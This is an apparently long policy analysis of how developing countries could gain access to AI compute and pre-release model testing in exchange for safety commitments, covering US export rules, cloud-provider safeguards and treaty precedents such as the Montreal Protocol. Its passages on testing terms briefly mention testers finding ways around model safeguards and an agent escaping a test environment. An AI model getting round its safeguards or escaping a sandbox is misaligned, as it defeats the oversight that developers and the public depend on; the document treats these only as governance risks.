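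Pax Silica counts as conditional on alignment because the State Department chose to build it with allies and partners. Evidence from outside the coalition also suggests that access depends on alignment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in a headline that the United States had relaxed its AI chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates "following support in Iran conflict". This order of events does not prove that the United States relaxed the curbs in return for support, but other governments could easily conclude that they would get chips faster by showing loyalty than by passing a safety law.

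### Choosing a patron or using the rivalry

Schoemaker argues that these offers leave poor states only the choice to "accept this patron or that one". Europe has leverage from its market and from the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Poorer states have less leverage, so each bloc can present its own terms as the only realistic ones. He warns that governments may stop looking for a third option, such as pooling their purchases and compute with their neighbours.

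The lists of signatories suggest that, so far, countries do not have to choose strictly between the two blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed China's agreement three weeks later. Brazil signed the Chinese agreement a month after taking part in the G7's discussions. Neither bloc appears to have punished them, and China has publicly said that members may work with others. Signing two declarations is easy, but a country would face a harder choice if an American supplier refused to ship chips to a data centre that also served Chinese companies, or if its ministries had built all their systems on one side's software.

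Some observers see the rivalry as an advantage for poorer countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune that China's organisation could be seen as a response to Pax Silica, the American coalition, and that Xi was presenting China as a reliable partner for developing countries. If each side is responding to the other, a recipient can wait for a better offer. But Li Qiang proposed the organisation five months before Pax Silica began, so Pax Silica can't have been the original reason for it. Competition may explain why Xi came to Shanghai in person with specific pledges, though he would probably have brought some anyway to launch a new organisation.

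Rivalry improves a recipient's terms most when both sides offer the same thing. The United States mainly offers advanced chips, finance and closed models, while China offers training, applications and open-weight models. Indonesia can use a free Chinese model to negotiate a lower price for an American one, because the two can do many of the same tasks, but an offer of Chinese seminars won't get it a lower price for Nvidia chips. Competition should therefore do more to lower the price of using AI than to improve access to the chips needed to train it.

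That leverage depends on Chinese models staying open. Schaefer says Xi's speech signalled continued support for open source, but she reports speculation that the cost of training powerful models and the danger of releasing them could push Chinese companies to close them. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some open models. Schoemaker's third option faces the same risk. He argues that poorer countries have room to build for themselves if good open models remain available and the frontier companies' lead proves fragile. If both assumptions fail, a regional pool would still have plenty of use for its chips but might need a patron to supply the models.

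The United States and China could also start to coordinate. Fortune reported that, after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance. If they set a common safety condition for exports of chips and models, a developing country could no longer avoid it by changing supplier. The developing country would have less room to bargain over the price of access, but its promise to enforce the condition would be worth more to both powers.

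Testing may be the easiest kind of help for a government to accept from both sides. An institute in Jakarta could contribute Indonesian prompts to the Chinese academy's evaluation initiative and also ask to join the Network's next exercise. Both projects would benefit from its Indonesian speakers, and tests of public models reveal few secrets. The institute would have to be more careful if it wanted early access to an American model, since the developer might refuse to share it with a team that also worked with a Chinese government laboratory.

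## When governments and companies would agree to provide access

A developing country that wants compute or a place in a safety test often needs several providers to agree. To equip a data centre in Jakarta, Indonesia needs a chip company to sell it the chips and the US government to license the sale. It needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer may have to ask the US government first. Each provider weighs what it would gain from the recipient's commitment against its own costs and risks, and any of them can end the deal by refusing.

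### Governments that control exports

The American government wants other countries to build on American technology, and it wants to keep the best of that technology from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same press release describes the United States as committed to the worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

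Dennis and colleagues also point out that sharing access could help a frontier state's companies expand in growing markets and strengthen recipients' support for the rules that state prefers. These motives give states more reason to share with countries that will buy a lot later or whose support matters in a negotiation.

The main reason to refuse access is the risk that chips or computing time will be diverted to someone the government meant to exclude. Quartz (2026) reported concern in May that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, without the required licences. A government that approves a shipment gets the blame if the chips are diverted, but few people notice if the shipment persuades the recipient to stop another smuggler.

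Governments also put their own users first. A January 2026 rule lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security approve sales of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. Law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lists conditions that include enough supply in the United States, independent testing there, identity checks and safeguards on remote access.

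If the US government will consider selling H200s to its main rival on these terms, it would struggle to argue that the same chips are too dangerous to sell to a Kenyan university under them. But because of the supply condition, a poor country could meet every security requirement and still have to wait when chips are scarce.

The United States has already written one large scheme of conditional access, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that the rule aimed to give advanced models and large clusters of chips to companies and destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. It resembled the exchange that researchers propose, although its conditions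 were mainly about protecting chips and models from theft and diversion.

The Trump administration declined to enforce the scheme from May 2025, amid protests from industry and American partners, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, called the rule "unabashedly nationalistic" and argued that it would greatly favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud companies. A future scheme could also be dropped unless the sellers and at least some buyers support it.

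The decision to provide access to models is easier for China's government, because each extra download of an open-weight model costs it almost nothing and may add another user of Chinese technology.

### Companies that sell chips and cloud services

Chip makers and cloud companies both want new markets, but they have different incentives to offer discounts. A chip maker is paid once and then loses control of the product. As long as other buyers would pay full price for every chip, selling to Ghana at a discount reduces its revenue. A cloud company keeps the machines and hopes that start-ups that begin on free credits will pay full price later. It can also give away unbooked hours on the condition that it can interrupt the work when a paying customer needs the machines. This suits fine-tuning jobs, which can save their progress and resume the next night, but not a hospital's advice line, which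 must stay available.

Neither kind of company gains much from the safety commitment itself. If Panama's customs officers search more containers, the American government and perhaps the public benefit, while the cloud company gives up revenue. The government would therefore have to pay the company or offer it something else, such as faster export approval. It could also make a contribution a condition of something the company already needs, such as a permit to build a data centre.

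Companies also worry about legal liability. A supplier that knows a customer will break export rules can be liable, so someone has to check each customer, and checking a small university may take as much work as checking a large bank. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight duties could affect American companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. If only one company adopted strict checks, it might lose customers to competitors, so most companies would prefer a rule that binds them all.

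### Companies that own frontier models

Dennis and colleagues note that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and that Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure AI benefits everyone. Such promises make it embarrassing for a company to refuse every request for access, but they don't commit it to any particular amount.

Developers have a more practical reason to agree to testing. If a Kenyan tester finds that an unreleased model discloses patients' records when asked in Kiswahili, the company can fix the fault before hospitals use the model. A favourable result from an independent institute may also help a company sell to cautious governments, especially after incidents like the July breach of Hugging Face.

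Companies also have reasons to refuse early access. Testers would learn what the next model can do and roughly when it will appear, which competitors would like to know. A tester who finds a way around the safeguards could leak the method. With enough access, a dishonest tester could collect the model's answers and use them to train a rival. A company racing to release a model also won't want to wait for twenty institutes to finish testing. Many developers would probably prefer a contractor who reports only to them over a government institute that can publish its findings.

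### What one per cent would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. One per cent of that is $7.4 billion, about two and a half times the UN fund's target. At the commercial price of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, $7.4 billion would buy nearly 3 billion GPU-hours, the output of about 338,000 chips running for a year.

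A useful programme could be far smaller. Giving each of 50 countries a million GPU-hours a year would cost $125 million at the same price, which is less than 0.02% of the four companies' capital spending. The true cost would be lower if much of the work ran on idle chips.

The companies could afford either sum, but shareholders might not accept the larger one, because companies make capital investments in expectation of a return. Chips that serve free users can't serve paying ones or train the company's next model. Each company would also pay the full cost of its contribution, while all of them would benefit from a safer industry. Barrett found the same problem among rich countries.

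Legislators have other objections. Voters may ask why foreign researchers get free chips while local universities wait for them, or why a data centre that serves other countries uses the local grid. If the government compensated the companies, that money would compete with funding for schools and hospitals.

The larger sum also raises a security problem. Three billion GPU-hours is enough for about 43 training runs at California's frontier threshold. A legislator who accepted the cost could still refuse to let anyone distribute that much compute without strict controls. The $125 million programme would raise this worry much less, provided that no recipient could combine the grants.

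### Safeguards on shared compute

A provider can reduce its risk most by keeping the chips and letting the recipient use them remotely. The recipient then cannot resell the chips, and the provider can see how much computing power each customer uses. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for governments that regulate AI. They compare this role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some.

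The provider starts with identity checks to find out who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible controls by technical readiness and classes these checks as achievable in the near term. One company can easily carry them out, but a customer it refuses can go to another company or split its work among several. A pooled facility could have universities vouch for their own researchers and then compare its list of refused users with those of other facilities.

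The provider then keeps usage records. It already has most of them, because it bills customers by how many chips they used and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable for oversight now. Software can also estimate whether a job is training a model, using power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari reports that such software has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

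Software that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both prohibited and permitted jobs would still raise many false alarms. If a facility runs 1,000 jobs in a month and 20 are prohibited training runs, the software would flag 19 of the prohibited jobs and 49 of the permitted ones. About seven in ten warnings would be false, so a person should investigate each warning before the provider suspends anyone.

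A limit on very large training runs takes less guesswork to enforce. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would not need to enforce the limit on small grants, since a recipient of a million GPU-hours a year would take 69 years to reach California's threshold.

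The more realistic danger in a small facility is that somebody removes the safeguards from an open-weight model or runs hacking agents. Usage totals would not reveal either, so the provider would have to rely on identity checks, complaints from victims and its right to suspend the account. Suspension works best in steps, beginning with a question to the user and a pause on the suspicious job, because cutting off a whole university over one student's experiment would punish hundreds of other users.

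Providers also can't use cloud records to check whether a recipient has kept most safety promises. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation, without access to the customer's code and data. They suggest that further research could let customers prove such facts without exposing the rest of their code and data. For now, a provider can verify a promise not to train above a threshold on the provider's machines much more easily than a promise to test every medical model.

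Shipped chips are harder to supervise. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the meters would be in wide enough use some time between 2032 and 2034. Until then, a provider that ships chips depends on inspections and on the honesty of the people running the facility.

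### How American rules reach a facility abroad

For years, American law treated renting a chip differently from shipping one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing did not count as an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the use of chips that required a licence to ship to China.

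The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in listed countries under American arms embargoes, including China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. The rule applies wherever the data centre is.

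"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A facility that supplied a million GPU-hours a year would need only 114 H100s running continuously, so it would stay below the threshold even if every user were Chinese.

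Larger facilities have to be more careful. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, sites count together if they share resources and balance work as one system. If a data centre that began by serving Thai hospitals later rents 800 H100s to a company in Shanghai, it can need a licence for the new use even though the original shipment was lawful. A regional facility that planned to pay its electricity bill by renting out spare chips would have to count the chips it rented to Chinese customers.

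The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In most cases, companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence, though this exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Malaysian university therefore needs a licence to build its own cluster, while an American cloud company can install the same chips nearby and rent them to the university.

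This makes independence harder to obtain than access. A country on the list that cares most about owning its chips now needs US permission for each shipment, unless it can get approval in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let trusted data centres abroad apply once for authorisation, so that exporters would not need a licence for each shipment. A regional facility with good security and open records would be a reasonable candidate for similar treatment.

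Kenya isn't on the list of five, so a facility there would avoid the new destination requirement, but the limit on Chinese customers would still apply. Kenya's position could also change. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or trade blacklisting. This approach is much closer to the exclusion design than to a reward.

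Few countries have done more for joint testing than Singapore, which ran the models in two rounds of the Network's exercises and signed the September statement on frontier AI. The bureau included it on the list anyway, because the criterion was the risk of diversion. Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws, and it began reviewing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). When a developing country seeks chips, its record on smuggling is likely to count for more than its record on AI safety.

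The list does give Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand something to bargain over. Each could offer stricter inspections of cargo and data centres in return for removal from the list or a faster licence. Removal would cost the American government almost no money, and the inspections would address the reason it gave for listing the four countries. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so these governments can propose terms early.

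Any such agreement should allow for rapid changes in US export rules. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their current activities. Less than six months later, the new rule gave data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence.

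### Terms for testing an unreleased model

A developer's risk depends greatly on how the tester accesses the model. For most language tests, the tester can send questions over a secure connection while the model stays on the developer's machines. The developer can record every question and end the session at any time. For more sensitive work, testers could use a locked room at the developer's office or at a trusted institute, without phones or an outside connection. Almost no test of safeguards in Telugu requires the developer to hand over the model's weights.

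Confidentiality in joint testing should have an end date. A developer can reasonably ask a Kenyan institute to keep an unreleased model's existence secret until launch. But if the institute could never tell its own health ministry what its tests found, Kenya would supply free labour and get no help with its own AI rules. A workable agreement would let the institute brief named officials immediately and publish a summary soon after release.

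Providers will also want to vet the testers. They could check identities, criminal records and links to competing laboratories, and require training in handling secrets. If only the provider's government can approve testers, it can keep a country out of a test by rejecting its nominees, without formally excluding it. The agreement could require a reason for each rejection, even if only a general one, and let the institute nominate someone else.

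The agreement also needs a rule for publishing attack methods. Software-security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Testers could do the same for ordinary failures, but withhold the method permanently if the developer can't fix the problem or the model's weights are already public. Without a deadline, a developer could use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result.

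Liability may be the hardest term for a poor institute. If an agent escaped from the test environment and damaged a company's computers, the cost could exceed the institute's annual budget. A safer arrangement is for the developer to host the test and accept responsibility for what its model does, unless the tester breaks the agreed rules. The developer should also promise not to sue testers for tricking the model into harmful answers, since that is part of safety testing.

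None of this is very expensive. Suppose a developer hosts two visiting specialists for a year at $100,000 each, assigns them half the time of an engineer who costs $400,000, and spends $100,000 on computing. That would cost $500,000 per country, or $10 million for 20 countries, which is less than a tenth of the price of the modest compute programme above. Developers who refuse are more likely to be concerned about secrecy, delay or their own government than about money.

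### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain had about as strong a claim to early access as any foreign country could. It had set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers had since voluntarily let the institute test models before release. Bloomberg has described the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and became public two days after President Trump met Britain's prime minister at the UN.

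A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and gave the reason "Because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, places the request amid White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models. This concern is a serious reason, because if a new model can find weaknesses in American computers, the government will want time to repair them before anyone else has the model, including partner countries.

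Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only certain American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad. Politico said the company appeared to be complying with the request, which was enough to interrupt British testing without a new law or a public decision.

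On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' account in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' account gives no reason for the reversal, so it is unclear whether British pressure, the companies' wishes or a finished American review caused it.

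Britain's access depended on the American government both when it was interrupted and when it resumed, even though Britain is a close intelligence partner and developers know and value its institute. A poorer state would usually have fewer ways to object, and its absence from a test would attract less attention in Washington. Such a state should probably assume that an agreement with a developer alone could fail in the same way.

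The United States might still agree to give some poorer countries access, since the worry stated in this episode was about securing American systems first and applied to partners in general. Kenya could ask for something less sensitive than Britain's tests, such as two weeks to check a model in Kiswahili after the American review and before public release. The agreement would need written consent from both the American government and the company, and should specify what Kenya gets if Washington later objects. This could be access on the day of release, with the developer's engineers available to fix any problems the Kenyan team finds.

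### What providers could accept

The grades below are estimates based on present motives and rules, and a new model or a smuggling scandal could move any of them.

| Request | When providers could accept it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Idle or interruptible cloud time, up to about a million GPU-hours per country a year | Now | It costs little, the provider can stop it, and it is far too small for frontier training |
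| Places in joint tests of public models | Now | The tests reveal few secrets, and the provider gains speakers of other languages |
| Prompt warnings about serious faults | Now, if the warning leaves out methods of attack | An attack prevented abroad may also protect the provider |
| A steady supply of several hundred chips by remote access | Under safeguards | Identity checks, usage records and suspension can control most of the risk |
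| A regional facility that owns its chips | Under safeguards | The chips could be diverted, so the provider will want inspections, and some host countries need export licences |
| Pre-release tests of languages, fraud and privacy | Under safeguards | Testers don't need the model's weights, but the provider's government may insist on its own review first |
| Pre-release tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities | For most countries, only under a wider treaty | The results could help attackers, and even Britain's early access was interrupted |
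| Enough compute to train a frontier model | Only under a wider treaty | It could create a new competitor and would require common limits on training |
| The weights of a closed frontier model | Only under a wider treaty, if at all | The provider can't take back a copy |
| Access that the provider's government has no right to suspend | Only under a wider treaty | The government would be giving up control that it has used even against a close ally |

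## What earlier treaties that traded technology or money for commitments achieved

The table lists four bargains from other fields in which governments exchanged technology or money for commitments. AI researchers have used some of them as models for their proposals.

| Bargain | What developing countries get | What they commit to | Money | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Civilian nuclear technology and training | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | Voluntary fund of about €90 million a year | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about whether civilian help encouraged weapons programmes |
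| Montreal Protocol, with a fund since 1991 | Grants for the added cost of complying | Phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | $4.5 billion approved | 99.5 per cent of these chemicals phased out worldwide |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017 | Extra time and practical help | Faster, simpler customs procedures | Small grants through the World Trade Organization (WTO), larger aid from donors | About three quarters of commitments in force by 2022, but fewer than half in the least developed countries |
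| Influenza framework, adopted in 2011 | A share of pandemic vaccines, and money for laboratories | Sharing samples of new influenza viruses | $28 million a year from companies | Contracts covering more than 400 million vaccine doses, as yet untested in a pandemic |

### Nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing countries' needs. The article doesn't specify an amount, a technology or a deadline, so a supplier can turn down a particular buyer without clearly breaking the treaty.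 A promise of "access to compute" in an AI agreement would have the same weakness.

The IAEA provides some of this help itself through its technical cooperation programme, which pays for equipment, visiting experts and training. Much of the work concerns cancer treatment, farming and radiation safety. Members fund the programme voluntarily, and their target was about €90 million a year in the early 2020s. A country qualifies by joining the agency, whether or not it has joined the treaty, which weakens the link between the help and the commitment. Pakistan, which built a bomb and never joined the treaty, has received the agency's help for decades.

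Civilian nuclear assistance can also bring a country closer to building a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium, and engineers who learn to handle nuclear fuel can use the same skills in a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India's case was part of a pattern. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. His book *Atomic Assistance*, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, adds case studies such as American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986.

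These agreements between pairs of countries did not include the IAEA's programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the agency's projects since 1972 and found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The finding does not extend to help with cancer treatment or farming.

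The main problem with both studies is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so its ambition could explain both the agreements and the weapons programme. Statistical controls for wars and rivalries only partly solve this, because nobody can measure the ambition directly. A few unusual countries can also change the results, because only about thirty have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons.

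Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained which countries nuclear suppliers helped. Suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and limit their adversaries' influence. A supplier that favours an ally with dangerous neighbours is helping a country that has its own reasons to want a bomb.

Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann's first article in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his own research, Matthew Kroenig attributes the danger mainly to sensitive help, such as uranium enrichment plants, and much less to ordinary reactors. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His case is Yugoslavia, where foreign contacts made it easier for talented scientists to leave.

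Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that energy programmes increase technical capacity but finds that countries with them have not been significantly more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons. He attributes this to outsiders who feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. An energy programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence services, and a country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s the United States used this dependence, along with its military ties, to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop work towards a bomb.

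Miller and Fuhrmann could both be partly right, because the same reactor can make a bomb easier to build and give the supplier a way to object. If so, civilian help is safest when the supplier can cut it off and keeps monitoring how the recipient uses it. Rented compute is easier to cut off than a reactor, while a shipped cluster of chips is more like the reactor.

Compute is dual-use too, since the same cluster can train a translation model or a hacking agent. But inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium to check whether any is missing, whereas anyone who obtains a model can copy it and the original stays where it was. Even with physical material, Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that inspections can trigger a response quickly enough to stop a diversion. He also notes that the IAEA has to promote nuclear power, prevent military use and improve safety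 without a clear order of priority. An AI body that both granted compute and policed its use would face a similar conflict.

The two bargains also differ in what recipients give up. Many countries that signed the treaty could plausibly have built a bomb one day, so the nuclear powers valued their promise not to. Few developing countries could train a frontier model, so their promise not to train one is worth little.

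### Grants for giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out. Both expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator, and together they had more than a third of the world's people. If they had used CFCs on the scale rich countries had, their use could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

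India and China wanted money and technology before they would join the Montreal Protocol. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years. They would add up to $80 million if more developing countries joined, which negotiators understood to mean $40 million each for China and India. The United States had opposed a new fund and dropped its objection only shortly before the meeting. The agreed text said the fund would not prejudice arrangements for other environmental problems. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

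The protocol also put pressure on China and India by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have become more costly as membership grew. The timing suggests that the fund mattered, but it can't show whether the two countries would have joined for the grants alone.

The fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of compliance, which is the extra expense a country has because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $600,000 on new machines. Its new chemicals cost an extra $50,000 a year, which the fund covers for two years, and the conversion saves $40,000 elsewhere. The incremental cost is $660,000. If a company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, the grant falls by a quarter to $495,000.

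Recipients also help govern the fund. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group. Under the amended protocol, developing countries' capacity to comply depends on the money and technology arriving. A country that can't comply because it hasn't received enough help can notify the other parties, which suspends any non-compliance procedure until they have considered its case.

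The Multilateral Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion by 2025, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Approvals averaged about $128 million a year, close to the estimated price of giving 50 countries a million GPU-hours each. By June 2026 the fund had supported 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and developing countries had phased out CFCs and four other groups of chemicals. The fund counts 510,094 tonnes eliminated, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, which works out at roughly $8,800 in approved funding per tonne.

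The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. Developing countries are still replacing hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) found that these countries were ahead of schedule. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the system to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

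These results are better than those of any other bargain discussed here. The trade restrictions and the affordable substitutes developed by chemical companies also contributed, and the fund's own figures can't separate their effects from the fund's. The fund may have helped mainly by removing an excuse, since a government could hardly say it was too poor to convert when the fund had paid for the conversion.

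Small countries gained less. Only about 9 per cent of the money that the fund divides between countries with low and higher consumption went to the low consumers, because the fund pays incremental costs and a country with few factories has few to convert. As a result, the grants went mainly to the countries whose refusal could have done the most harm.

The Multilateral Fund has lasted because donors have refilled it every three years. Its budget rose to $965 million for 2024–2026. Experts then put the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, 57 per cent of the lower estimate, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier. The shortfall may not mean that donors are abandoning the bargain, since the Environmental Investigation Agency had complained the year before that the fund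 was underspending. Still, a recipient of compute would face the same uncertainty every three years, and chips wear out much sooner than a converted factory.

Under an ozone-style agreement, a provider would pay for compliance and offer no separate reward. The hypothetical port country described earlier would get $1.5 million a year for its inspectors and regulator instead of compute worth $2.5 million. The provider would save $1 million, but the country would join only if it valued the agreement itself. This was plausible for ozone, because damage to the ozone layer threatened every country's citizens. A government with no direct interest in stopping chip smuggling might want more than its costs covered.

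Compliance is also much easier to check for ozone than for AI. Scientists can compare the tonnes of chemicals that factories and importers report with samples of air, but no equivalent sample would reveal that a company in another country had skipped a safety test. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The method has limits, though. In November 2026 the parties were still trying to explain why the air contained more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports implied. They also failed to agree on operating terms for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South.

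The ozone commitment also had an end point, because a factory that had switched to another chemical had little reason to switch back. An AI regulator has to test each new model, and the standard will keep changing, so a single grant can't buy lasting compliance.

### Customs reforms that wait for help

WTO members concluded the Trade Facilitation Agreement in 2013 to speed up customs. Among other things, a member must publish its import rules, give traders advance decisions on how it will treat their goods, and let low-risk cargo through quickly. Rich countries had to do all this as soon as the agreement took effect.

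Developing countries could choose their own timetable by sorting each provision into one of three categories:

- Category A covers provisions the country applies at once, or within a year if it is a least developed country.
- Category B covers provisions it applies later, on a date it sets.
- Category C covers provisions it applies later and only with outside help.

For a category C provision, the country says what help it needs and works out dates with donors. If the help is late, the country can ask for more time, and if it still lacks the capacity, it doesn't have to apply the provision until it does. The WTO's facility offers grants of up to $200,000 for a project when a country can't find another donor. Most of the money comes from development banks and donor governments, which already had customs programmes and did not have to put a fixed sum into a common fund.

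By the fifth anniversary of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement in 2022, members had put about three quarters of their commitments into force. Rich countries had reached 100 per cent, as the agreement required, while the least developed countries were below half. These percentages are based on dates that members report to the WTO and don't measure how long goods wait at the border. A customs office can adopt a new online system, for example, and then lose its internet connection. WTO economists still estimate that the agreement raised world trade by more than $200 billion, which suggests that many of the reforms worked in practice.

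An AI agreement could copy the timetable fairly easily. A government might accept a duty to test AI products before its hospitals use them, put it in category C and ask for three trained testers, access to two models and 100,000 GPU-hours a year. The duty would begin once the help had arrived and the testers could do the work. This would address the Group of 77's objection to standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement. It would also give a small country a claim to help based on what it lacks, even if it has no port or large market.

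This flexibility lets a country delay an unwelcome duty by putting it in category C. In trade the damage is limited, because slow customs hurt the country's own exporters and consumers first. Delays in testing hospital software would also hurt the country's own people first. But a three-year delay in inspecting for smuggled chips would give smugglers a port to use in the meantime, and most of the harm would fall in other countries. A provider would therefore want those inspections from the first day, even if it had to send its own trainers and equipment.

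Customs equipment and training have little military use, so donors rarely need to worry about strengthening a rival. The same is true of a course on testing hospital chatbots, but much less so of a large grant of compute. Outsiders can partly check compliance in both fields. Anyone can see whether a government has published its customs rules, and importers complain when officers ignore them. Hospitals and AI companies could likewise report whether a regulator really tested a product, though they might keep quiet if skipping the test suited everyone involved.

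Developing countries had something valuable to offer in these trade talks, because faster customs clearance in India or Nigeria also helps foreign exporters. Customs reform could also contribute directly to an AI bargain, since officers who identify low-risk cargo quickly have more time to search suspicious containers for chips, provided they aren't judged only on speed.

### Virus samples for vaccines and money

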